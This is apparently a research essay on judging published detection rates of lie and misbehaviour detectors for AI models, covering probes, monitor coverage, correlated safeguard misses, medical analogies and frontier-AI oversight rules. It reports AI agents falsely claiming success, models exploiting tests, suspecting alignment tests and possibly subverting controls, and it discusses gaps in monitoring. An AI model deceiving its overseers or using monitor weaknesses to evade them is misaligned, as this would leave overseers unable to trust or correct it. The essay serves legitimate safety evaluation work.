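That last figure is too optimistic because it comes from choosing the winner after seeing the results, but some of the advantage was real. When Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half and picked a probe on one half, it came first on the other half 45% of the time, against about 6% by chance. They also generated a new dataset for each kind of deception, and the probe designed for that kind beat the standard probe in 12 of 16 cases. A lab that knows which kind of deception it is worried about can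 therefore gain something from a specialised probe.

Even the best specialised probes closed only about a third of the gap between the standard probe and probes trained on the same dataset, so different signals for different kinds of lie cannot explain the whole gap. Yoo and Skapars's results also suggest that at least some kinds of lie share features. Several overlapping signals would fit the evidence better than one universal signal or a separate signal for every kind of lie.

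The remaining explanation is that some of the models don't believe what the test's designers assume they believe. Hopkins and colleagues showed models examples in which the correct answers were starred, then starred wrong answers instead. Models often chose the starred answer and justified it without mentioning the star. The researchers labelled this a lie, but a model may not be able to tell that the star influenced it, so a detector that found no sign of lying could be right.

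Missing beliefs can't explain every failure. The model that Cooney and colleagues instructed, rather than trained, to hide the user's gender clearly had that information, yet the linear probe's AUROC on it was only 0.68. The did-you-lie probe did much better on the same task, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so its lower scores on the trained models may be due to the training. The training may have produced a weaker belief than the prompt did, or changed the activations so that an equally real lie was harder to detect.

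## How to discount a reported result

A lab that has found several of these problems in a paper still has to decide what catch rate to expect. It needs to discount the reported figure by lowering it, adding uncertainty around it, or both. Medical researchers face the same task when they combine studies of uneven quality. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) explains that an analyst can shift the estimate to correct for a bias of known size, but should also widen the range around it when the size is unknown.

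They tried this on eight studies of a treatment for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood. Only one study was a randomised trial, and the doses and populations differed from those relevant to the British decision. Adjusting for the biases moved the combined estimate about 10% further from "no effect" and almost tripled its variance, which made the range around it roughly 70% wider. So discounting can increase the estimated effect, and the added uncertainty can matter more than the change in the estimate.

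Turner and colleagues first write down the exact question the decision depends on, then imagine a flawless version of each study. A lab might ask, "What share of our coding agents' false reports will this detector catch at a 1% false positive rate?" A wrong threshold makes the real study differ from its flawless version, and the lab can often correct for that. But even the flawless version may have tested different models or lies than the ones in the lab's question, and the lab can usually only guess how much that matters.

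### The procedure

| Step | Effect on the expected catch rate | Effect on the range |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the TPR at the FPR the lab can afford | Usually lowers it | Adds sampling error |
| 2. Check the threshold and code | Moves it by the size of any error | Widens it if the code is unavailable |
| 3. Adjust for selection | Lowers it | Widens it if the number of attempts is unknown |
| 4. Ask what the labels measure | Can raise or lower it | Widens it, or makes the figure irrelevant |
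| 5. Allow for new data | Usually lowers it, by an unknown amount | Usually widens it most |
| 6. Test locally | Replaces most of the earlier estimate | Narrows it |

The lab's review capacity sets the highest false positive rate (FPR) it can handle, and the precision formula then gives the share of flags that will be correct at its base rate. If the paper reports only an AUROC, or a true positive rate (TPR) at a much higher FPR, the lab has no TPR at its own FPR to discount. It can ask the authors for the raw scores or go straight to its own test.

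If a lab finds that an error in the threshold or code inflated a reported result, it should reduce the result by exactly the amount the error added. For the lie-detection probe on the role-playing test, the lab should start from the corrected 73.2% and not reduce it again for the same error. If the authors released no code, the lab can't know whether there is a similar error, so it should widen its range of plausible scores. It should extend the range mostly downwards, because authors are more likely to notice mistakes that hurt their score.

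If a paper states how many variants the team tried, a lab can use the best-of-many calculation to estimate the inflation and subtract it. Otherwise, the lab has to assume a number of attempts, and it should state that assumption. Statistics from the wider literature can't replace the missing number. Faridani shows that no method can put an upper limit on the exaggeration from published test statistics alone without assuming how results were selected. He imagines an editor who publishes each result with a probability equal to the chance that the true effect exceeds some threshold. The published statistics then look exactly like those from a field where every true effect exceeds that threshold.

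Correcting random label errors raises the estimate, while correcting a biased proxy can raise or lower it. If the labels measure a different property from the one the lab cares about, the lab should set the figure aside rather than apply a standard correction for label errors. The weapons-warning test had many disputed labels. But when Cooney and colleagues audited another team's version of the test, the reviewer called only one label plainly wrong, and Cooney and colleagues judged that label correct. The reviewer also marked 15 questions as possibly ambiguous.

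The discount for new data is the hardest to estimate, because the measured drops range from almost nothing to nearly all of a detector's advantage over guessing. Occasionally a detector does better in the new setting. Across 31 open-weight models, all four of Cooney and colleagues' detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. A figure from a small model could therefore be too low for a lab's larger one, although they measured this trend only for lies that the models were prompted to tell.

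Comparisons between detectors seem to carry over to new settings better than catch rates do. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) tested detectors of deliberate interference on a simulated industrial process and a real plant, with a fixed limit on false alarms. Detectors that were relatively strong on one tended to be relatively strong on the other, but their catch rates didn't carry over. Neural-network detectors had the lowest catch rates on the plant. The study covers only two processes, but it supports widening the range less when a lab only wants to know which of two detectors is better.

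A lab can also measure how much its data resemble the benchmark. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two common lists of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On a scale based on shared words, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real messages. Most of those messages were ordinary, so the lists may be closer to real attacks than to this sample. A large gap is a reason to widen the range, but no formula converts the gap into percentage points.

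The local test should use the lab's own model as well as its own tasks. Some detectors rely on a model's answers to questions about itself, and models differ in how often they confess to behaviours they don't have. Cooney and colleagues asked ordinary models about four hidden behaviours that none of them had. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions about each behaviour, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

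### Shrinkage and its limit

Statisticians have a standard correction for the luck in a selected result. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) concludes that statistically significant results need shrinkage, which pulls each reported figure towards the average for its field:

adjusted figure = w × reported figure + (1 − w) × field's average

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

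Here σ is the standard error of the reported figure, and τ is the standard deviation of true performance across the field. The weight w is the share of the variation in reported figures that comes from real differences, which is called the figure's reliability. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate version of this method at Meta, which launches the product changes that look best in experiments.

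The formula works well when sampling error is the only problem. In the earlier example of 20 detectors whose true accuracies averaged 80%, τ and σ were both two percentage points, so w was 0.5. The winner's expected score of 85.3% shrinks to about 82.7%, which removes the half of its lead over the average that came from luck.

The adjustment changes a typical published catch rate much less. Suppose a paper reports a catch rate of 97% on 200 lies, with a standard error of 1.2 points, while the field's average is 75% and τ is 15 points. Then w is 0.994, and the adjusted rate is 96.9%. A larger test would shrink the reported rate even less. Mudd and colleagues prove that their estimate approaches the truth as the sample grows, but they assume that the original measurement is unbiased. If the benchmark is easier than the lab's own data, adding benchmark cases only makes the formula give more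 weight to a biased figure.

Sampling error is often the smallest error in a published figure, so a lab has to add the variance of the other errors to σ². If it guesses that labels, selection and new data together produce a typical error of 15 points, w falls to about 0.5 and the adjusted figure to 86%. A guess of 10 points gives 90%, and a guess of 30 points gives 79%. The formula keeps the calculation consistent, but the adjusted figure now depends mostly on the guess.

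The field's average is a guess too. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) bases its correction on more than 20,000 clinical trials, but nobody has a comparable record for detectors. Averaging published catch rates would carry their selection bias into the correction. It is also unclear which detectors belong to the same field, since a tool's accuracy at recognising AI-written essays is little evidence of how well a probe will catch sabotage.

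Mudd and colleagues shrink extreme results less than moderate ones, to preserve the strongest signals. This makes sense for one company's experiments, which all follow similar rules. Doing the same with research papers would be risky, because McGreivy and Hakim found that the most impressive speed claims were the most likely to come from comparisons with weak baselines.

Shrinkage also corrects for only some kinds of selection. According to Mudd and colleagues, a company that tests many different changes and launches the best needs no further correction, but one that tests a single change repeatedly and keeps only the good results does. By the same logic, shrinkage can correct for picking the best of 20 detector designs, but not for testing one design 20 times and reporting its best score.

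### Choosing between two detectors

The figures in this example are illustrative. A lab wants to catch agents that falsely report success, and it can tolerate an FPR of 1%. Detector A has a TPR of 97% at that rate on its authors' benchmark, which contains 200 real cases. Detector B has a TPR of 85% at the same rate in an outside team's test, on transcripts much like the lab's own.

The lab reads detector A's code and finds that its authors set the threshold on the benchmark's harmless cases. With a threshold from separate cases, the TPR is 96%. The authors also picked the best of five variants, which adds about 1.6 points if the variants were equally good and made independent errors. Subtracting that leaves about 94%.

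Next, the lab has to allow for the difference between the benchmark's data and its own. The lies in the benchmark were all told on instruction, while the lab's agents misreport without being told to. The lab can't calculate how much this difference could lower the reported result, so it writes down four drops that it considers equally likely: 0, 10, 20 and 40 points. For detector B, whose test data were closer to the lab's, it writes down 0, 2, 4 and 10 points.

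| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported TPR | 97% | 85% |
| After corrections of known size | 94% | 85% |
| Range after allowing for new data | 54–94% | 75–85% |
| Average of the four possibilities | 76.5% | 81% |
| Caught in a local test with 200 real cases | 76% | 84% |
| 95% range from the local test | 70–82% | 79–89% |

Before the local test, detector B is the better choice on average. Detector A starts nine points ahead, but its expected drop is 13.5 points larger (17.5 points, compared with 4 for detector B). If the lab's transcripts closely resembled detector A's benchmark, the lab might expect detector A to drop only five points, and detector A would be the better choice.

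The decision is still close, because detector A turns out better in 44% of the combinations if the two drops are unrelated. A lab that is especially worried about a bad outcome has a stronger reason to choose detector B, whose worst case is 75%, compared with 54% for detector A.

A local test with 200 real cases narrows each range to about five or six points either way. The shrinkage formula would then give detector A's local result about 96% of the weight and what the lab had inferred from the paper the other 4%. Running both detectors on the same cases also makes the comparison more precise. If both catch 140 of the cases, detector A alone catches 12, detector B alone catches 28, and both miss 20, then detector B leads by eight points, with a 95% range of about two to 14.

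Few labs will have 200 real examples of a rare behaviour, so they may have to create some by instructing agents to misbehave. The test would then measure how well the detectors catch instructed misbehaviour, so the lab would have to keep part of its allowance for new data.

### The rule of three

A low FPR takes far more cases to confirm than a catch rate does. If a detector's true FPR is p, the chance that it raises no alarm on n independent harmless cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than p, a lab with no false alarms needs enough cases to make that chance 5% or less:

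n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

This approximation is called the rule of three. Kaur applies it to tests for harmful outputs, where the arithmetic is the same. The exact numbers are 299 cases for a rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. To support a claim that its FPR is at most 0.01%, a lab therefore needs about 30,000 harmless cases with no alarms.

These cases require little human review if real ones are rare. The lab can run the detector on 30,000 ordinary transcripts and have people read only those it flags.

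A good detector can easily fail this test. A detector with a true FPR of 0.005%, half the permitted rate, has a 78% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 30,000 cases. With one alarm, the lab could conclude only that the FPR is at most 0.016%, and it would need about 47,000 cases to support 0.01%. The lab should choose the number of cases and the permitted number of alarms in advance, because drawing new samples until one had no false alarms would be selecting a favorable result.

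Similar cases also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation within groups. If the 30,000 transcripts came from 3,000 users with ten each, and ρ were 0.1, they would provide as much evidence as about 16,000 independent transcripts.

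A clean test also doesn't limit the FPR on other material. A detector might raise false alarms only on conversations in Welsh, which a test in English would not reveal. Kaur argues more generally that a result on one distribution doesn't limit the result on another without an assumption that links the two.

### Running two detectors together

A lab might hope to make up for a disappointing catch rate by adding a second detector. If two detectors each miss 10% of real cases and their errors are independent, both miss only 1%. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that developers routinely assume something like this without measuring it. For miss rates p₁ and p₂ on the same cases, the share that both miss is

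p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two detectors' misses. With two miss rates of 10%, this is 1% plus 9% times ρ:

| Correlation between misses | Real cases that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.28 | 3.5% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports experiments in which pairs of models judged the same claims. The correlation between their errors was 0.25 when the models answered in text and 0.28 when probes read their activations. For one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Using different families therefore helps, but the errors are still far too correlated to justify multiplying the miss rates as if the errors were independent.

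The error correlation of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which had nine language models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. The effective number of independent votes is k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of judges and ρ is the error correlation. For this panel it was about 2.2, and adding more such judges could not raise it above about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for judges with positively correlated errors. Kohli chose to include many items on which people disagree, so errors might overlap less on clearer cases.

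Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on two older open-weight models. In every comparison precise enough to tell, multiplying the safeguards' separately measured failure rates made the combined system look safer than it was. The same method predicted that the system would refuse 60% of a set of harmless requests, but it refused 83%. Much of the overlap in the safeguards' failures arose because the models answered some harmful requests more readily than others even without any safeguard.

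Adding a second detector can still be worthwhile. In the example above, detectors A and B missed 24% and 16% of the 200 real cases. If their errors were independent, about 4% of the cases would have gotten past both detectors, but 10% did. Flagging a case when either detector does would therefore catch 90%, up from 84% with detector B alone. It would also cause more false alarms, on up to 2% of harmless cases if each detector has an FPR of 1%. Before adding detector A, the lab should check how many more cases detector B would catch alone if its threshold were lowered until its FPR matched the pair's.

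The lab can measure the overlap in misses by running both detectors on the same real cases, but confirming a very low joint miss rate takes a large sample. If both detectors miss the same two cases out of 200, the measured joint miss rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 3.6%. That result could not rule out a correlation of 0.28 between the detectors' misses.

### Matching the evidence to the decision

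The discount a lab needs also depends on how it will use the detector. Cooney and colleagues' weak hope is that detectors can serve as one auditing tool among many. For that, a detector only has to help the lab find more bad transcripts per hour of review than it would find otherwise. Detector A might catch 54% or 94% of the false reports, and even at 54% it would be far better than reading transcripts at random.

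High-confidence claims about a model's beliefs require much more evidence. Kaur gives a rule for how much evidence a decision needs. Suppose a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. To justify release, the evidence has to cut those odds by a factor of 100.

When a detector raises no flag, the odds that the model is lying fall by a factor of (1 − FPR) ÷ (1 − TPR). For detector A, that factor would be 33 at the published catch rate (TPR) of 97%, but it is only about four at the 76% measured in the local test. Discounting the catch rate by 21 points therefore shrinks the factor by almost 90%. The discount matters much more for a claim that relies on the absence of a flag than for a decision about which transcripts to read.

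Asking the model again doesn't solve this, because whatever hid the first lie from the detector will probably hide the second. At a TPR of 97%, two unflagged answers would cut the odds that the model is lying by a factor of about 1,000, but only if the detector's misses were independent. Kaur warns of the same mistake in tests by human attackers, where an expert who tries a hundred prompts, each informed by the last, has run only one trial.

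Cooney and colleagues describe two obstacles to the strong hope besides the difficulty of verifying beliefs. A model might recognise the test and make its lies easier to detect than they would be in real use. Testers must also challenge the detector as hard as the training of a leading model would, but with far less computing power. Even on prompted lies, their best probe for GLM 5.1, a capable open-weight model, had a balanced accuracy of only 0.91. If its false positive rate were 1%, it would miss about 17% of the lies.

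Researchers seem to accept that standards should depend on how a result will be used. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) describes a meeting of about 25 people from AI labs, government institutes and universities. The participants emphasised that a document making safety claims about a deployed model should meet a higher standard than a paper exploring a new technique. Twelve of the 15 who voted on the question said that researchers must document how a method transfers to other data.

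### The case for and against a fixed discount

A regulator might prefer to skip most of this work and cut every published catch rate by the same fraction, say a fifth. Anyone could apply the rule, and no developer could argue for a smaller cut by hiring better statisticians. The rule would also avoid relying on expert guesses about each bias. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* notes that when experts' assumptions are wrong, the adjusted results carry the same errors.

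Governments already use simple rules of this kind. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* says that people who appraise public projects in Britain tend to be too optimistic, and it supplies standard percentages to add to their estimates when they lack better data. The recommended addition to capital costs is 2% to 24% for standard buildings and 10% to 200% for equipment and development. A similar scheme in medicine gives randomised trials a weight of 1, studies based on patient registries 0.5, and series of individual cases 0.2, according to *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis*.

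Both precedents use different numbers for different cases. The Treasury's percentages depend on the type of project, and the upper ones come from average overruns on past projects. Detector researchers have no such record. A new detector is also more like an equipment and development project than a standard building, and the range for those projects, 10% to 200%, leaves a lot to judgement.

Detectors vary too much for the same discount to suit them all. Cutting every reported result by a fifth would have understated the performance of Pangram, which did well in outside tests on ordinary English prose, and greatly overstated that of the linear probe, which performed close to chance on models trained to lie.

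A uniform cut can't help a lab choose between detectors, because it leaves their order unchanged. It would reduce detectors A and B from 97% and 85% to about 78% and 68%, so A would still lead despite its weaker evidence. If the regulator cut only self-reported figures, B would lead. But outside results need some discount too, and so do the figures for the lab's existing monitor. A lab that discounts only the new detector's figures will be biased towards keeping the monitor it has.

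A developer could also game the rule by choosing an easier benchmark, even if the cut itself isn't negotiable. If the easier benchmark raises the reported catch rate from 80% to 100%, it cancels a cut of a fifth.

Too large a discount can also do harm, because a lab may reject a detector that would have helped. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested ways to find agents that wrongly claimed success. When reviewers could read only 5% of the records, a detector based on word patterns found 51% of the false claims, while the best prompted judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found 6%. Suppose a regulator halved all catch rates and required at least 50% after the cut. The word-pattern detector would fail with 25.5%, even though that is about five times what reviewers would find by reading a random 5% of the records. The paper recommends this detector only for choosing which records people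 should read, and 25.5% would be enough for that.

A more workable rule would set a default discount for each type of evidence and let a developer replace it with a suitable local test result. Results on an author's own benchmark would get a large discount, and results from an outside test on similar data would get a smaller one. The defaults would be rough guesses at first. If developers had to report the published and local results together, regulators could gradually base the defaults on the measured drops between them.

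## What evidence labs and regulators require

Current rules don't specify how much to discount published detector results. Most require developers to have evidence for their claims but let them decide what evidence is good enough. Consumer law requires the least evidence. Medicine sometimes has the most, a randomised trial of a tool in everyday use. The rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) fall in between.

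### Advertising a text detector

Workado advertised its detector as 98% accurate at telling AI-written text from human writing. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that this claim was false, misleading or unsupported, since independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. The alleged cause was distribution shift, as the detector's model had been trained to classify only academic writing but Workado's customers were submitting marketing copy.

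The 53% is hard to interpret because the Federal Trade Commission's announcements and analysis don't give the false positive rate (FPR). The commission's official analysis of the settlement, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), gives 53% as the accuracy on AI-generated non-academic text, which would make it a true positive rate (TPR). The head of the commission's consumer protection bureau said the product did no better than a coin toss, but a coin toss would also flag half of all human writing. A detector that caught 53% of AI text and flagged 1% of human text would be quite useful, though it would still fall far short of what Workado advertised.

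The Federal Trade Commission approved the final order against Workado 3-0 in August 2025. Workado may now make claims about how well its AI-content detectors work only if the claims are not misleading and it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them when it makes them. According to the analysis, that evidence must be sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness, and Workado must post a description of it on the product's web pages within a day of making a claim. It must also keep the evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and send the commission compliance reports. The order lasts 20 years, and each violation can cost up to $53,088.

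The commission did not specify how much evidence is enough, which measure a company should use, what text it should test on, or how many human writers a detector may wrongly flag. Suppose a company tests a detector on equal numbers of human and AI-written essays, and it flags 98% of the AI-written essays and 2% of the human-written ones. The company can truthfully advertise 98% accuracy. At those rates, a university that runs the detector on 10,000 essays, 200 of them AI-written, would get 196 correct flags and 196 false ones.

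The order's loose wording is useful because a test fixed in 2025 would already be out of date. The order requires timely evidence, which could allow the commission to object to an accuracy figure that predates current writing models. But the order binds only Workado. Other sellers are subject to the general ban on deceptive claims, and those that advertise no accuracy figure have little to prove.

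### Outside tests and trials in medicine

The records software that Epic supplies to many American hospitals included a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had the model before outside researchers published a large test of it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) applied the model to the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, it flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

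Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues found that the original model had an AUROC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they left out predictions made after doctors had begun treatment, the model did no better than chance in some cases. Much of its apparent skill seems to have come from signs in the records that doctors already suspected sepsis, a form of data leakage.

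Testing a detector on old records can show that it performs poorly, but not how people would respond to its alarms. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis Early Warning System in the Emergency Department Setting* (Tarabichi and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of a warning based on Epic's sepsis score. For about half of 598 emergency patients, staff saw a flag in the record and a pharmacist received a notice. These patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. The trial was small, and the pharmacist's involvement may have mattered as much as the score. A hospital deciding whether to adopt the score, flag and pharmacist notice together would still learn more from this trial than from the score's AUROC.

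*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports the full results of a much larger Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, software first rated each scan's risk, and usually only one radiologist read the scans rated lower risk. Radiologists could also see where the software had marked suspicious areas.

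| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

False alarms were no more common with AI, and interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Many of the extra cancers might have stayed unnoticed until the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Finding them raises the share of cancers found at screening even if no woman benefits. The count of cancers between screenings avoids that problem but is less precise. It was 12% lower with AI, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI support reduced the workload without missing many more cancers,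 and weaker evidence that it prevented late diagnoses.

A benchmark of stored scans could not have established even the first of these, because it would have measured only the software. The result depends on whether radiologists follow the software's marks, ignore them, or get careless with scans it rates as low risk. A benchmark would also have labeled any undetected cancer "healthy", whereas the trial followed women until the missed cancers caused symptoms. Random assignment gave the trial's two groups about the same base rate, and the existing practice of double reading was a strong baseline.

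An AI lab could run a similar trial for fairly common behaviour. It could randomly assign agent sessions to its old monitor or a new one, have people read a random sample from each group, and compare what the monitors missed and how long the reviewers worked. Rare sabotage would be harder to study this way. About 0.8% of the women in the trial had cancer, or about 400 cases per group. If 0.01% of transcripts contained sabotage, the lab would need about four million transcripts per group to get as many cases. Missed cancers also tend to be found within a few years, whereas successful sabotage may never be discovered.

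### Rules and promises for frontier AI

Four sets of requirements now bear on whether a frontier lab's safeguards work:

| Requirement | Status | Evidence about safeguards | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Rigorous tests and a report on each of the riskiest models | The company, usually outside evaluators, and the European Commission |
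| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Binding | A published safety framework and no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | The state's attorney general |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Minimum internal standards for controls | An outside auditor and a committee of the company's board |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Company policy | A documented argument that the risk is acceptable | OpenAI, with some outside assessors |

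The EU code comes closest to a scientific standard. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree that their model evaluations will be internally valid (the result is not an artefact of the test), externally valid (the result holds outside the test) and reproducible. Safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed or they searched early for evaluators and found none.

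OpenAI has published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets the code and the California law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company commits to considering at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It must revise a report if further training or a new integration raises the risk. This rule makes sense for detectors because their catch rates can change when the model they monitor changes. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the underlying law since August 2026, but the code sets no minimum catch rate or maximum FPR for any safeguard, so a company could satisfy its general wording with a poor test that it describes well.

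The White House accord has firmer dates but vaguer commitments. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in September to independent audits and to protections against models getting into systems unexpectedly. The accord gave no deadlines, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House announced some in early December for SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

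The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The stated purpose of the controls is to "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company could meet the January deadline with a standard that requires a monitor on every agent but sets no limit on how much the monitor may miss.

Safety cases could require more evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes them as structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, like those used in other safety-critical industries. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can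 yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

Such a document is useful because it shows which claim depends on which figure. A lab might argue that its agents have not sabotaged anything because its monitor has raised no confirmed alarm. To support that argument, the lab needs the monitor's miss rate on sabotage and the share of sessions the monitor covers. A monitor that catches 90% of sabotage in the sessions it covers, but covers only 80% of sessions, will catch 72% overall if sabotage is equally common in the rest. Published detector papers measure only the miss rate. Coverage can be checked only inside the company. METR's pilot stress test of OpenAI's internal monitoring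 uncovered several vulnerabilities in October 2026, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

### Outside evaluators

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing could not have caught some recent incidents, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. For example, the company's monitors may not cover every deployment. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

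OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Two of the projects are directly relevant to detectors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months' work by six people on whether models try to subvert the controls on them.

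Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim depends on the fourth, because if monitors would miss the reasoning, a record with no detected attempts is very little evidence that none occurred.

The terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), restrict what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. It can, however, explain publicly how removals and refusals limit its conclusions.

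Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, welcomes the project and considers all four groups credible, but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users.

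The companies being tested control evaluators' access, and they may also be the evaluators' clients or possible buyers. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered acquiring Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire declined, which he takes as a good sign about its motives, but he thinks its project looks much like contract work. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that other critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. Those ties might bias an evaluator toward finding danger, while commercial ties might bias it the other way. Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, asks in *Schellman CEO* (2026) who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably gain if the government required accreditation, but her question is fair because the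 announced deadlines include no test of an auditor's competence.

Independent auditors would still need claims they can test and methods for testing them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and training may just have taught models to do well on the tests. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) partly addresses this by proposing that developers state specific safety claims and evaluators publicly try to verify or falsify them. Instead of "our monitor is effective", a developer would have to make a claim that an auditor can test, such as "our monitor catches at least 80% of attempts to disable logging,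 at a false positive rate of 0.1% per session".

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists what an evaluation report should contain, including the claim, the exact system tested, the effort allowed and the checks for misleading results. In one of its examples, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that would take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after reviewers excluded successes that came from exploiting the tests. In another, Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform, and the model answered correctly anyway, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. Its correct answers are therefore weak evidence of how it would act without that suspicion.

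Under the playbook's list, evaluators of a safeguard should describe the attacks they tried and the budget they had, but they need not report how often the safeguard stops harmless users. This omission is important for detectors because a filter that blocked every request would do very well in such a report. The playbook also leaves open how outsiders should evaluate claims about a model's own tendency to misbehave.

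### What labs keep back

Labs have sound reasons to withhold some details. An attacker who knows a monitor's threshold and prompt can test attacks on a copy until one passes. Test cases lose their value once they are public, because later models may learn them in training. OpenAI's playbook recommends private or new tasks for this reason. Real transcripts can contain users' private information, and the design of a good monitor may be worth money to a competitor.

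California's law lets a company remove material from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

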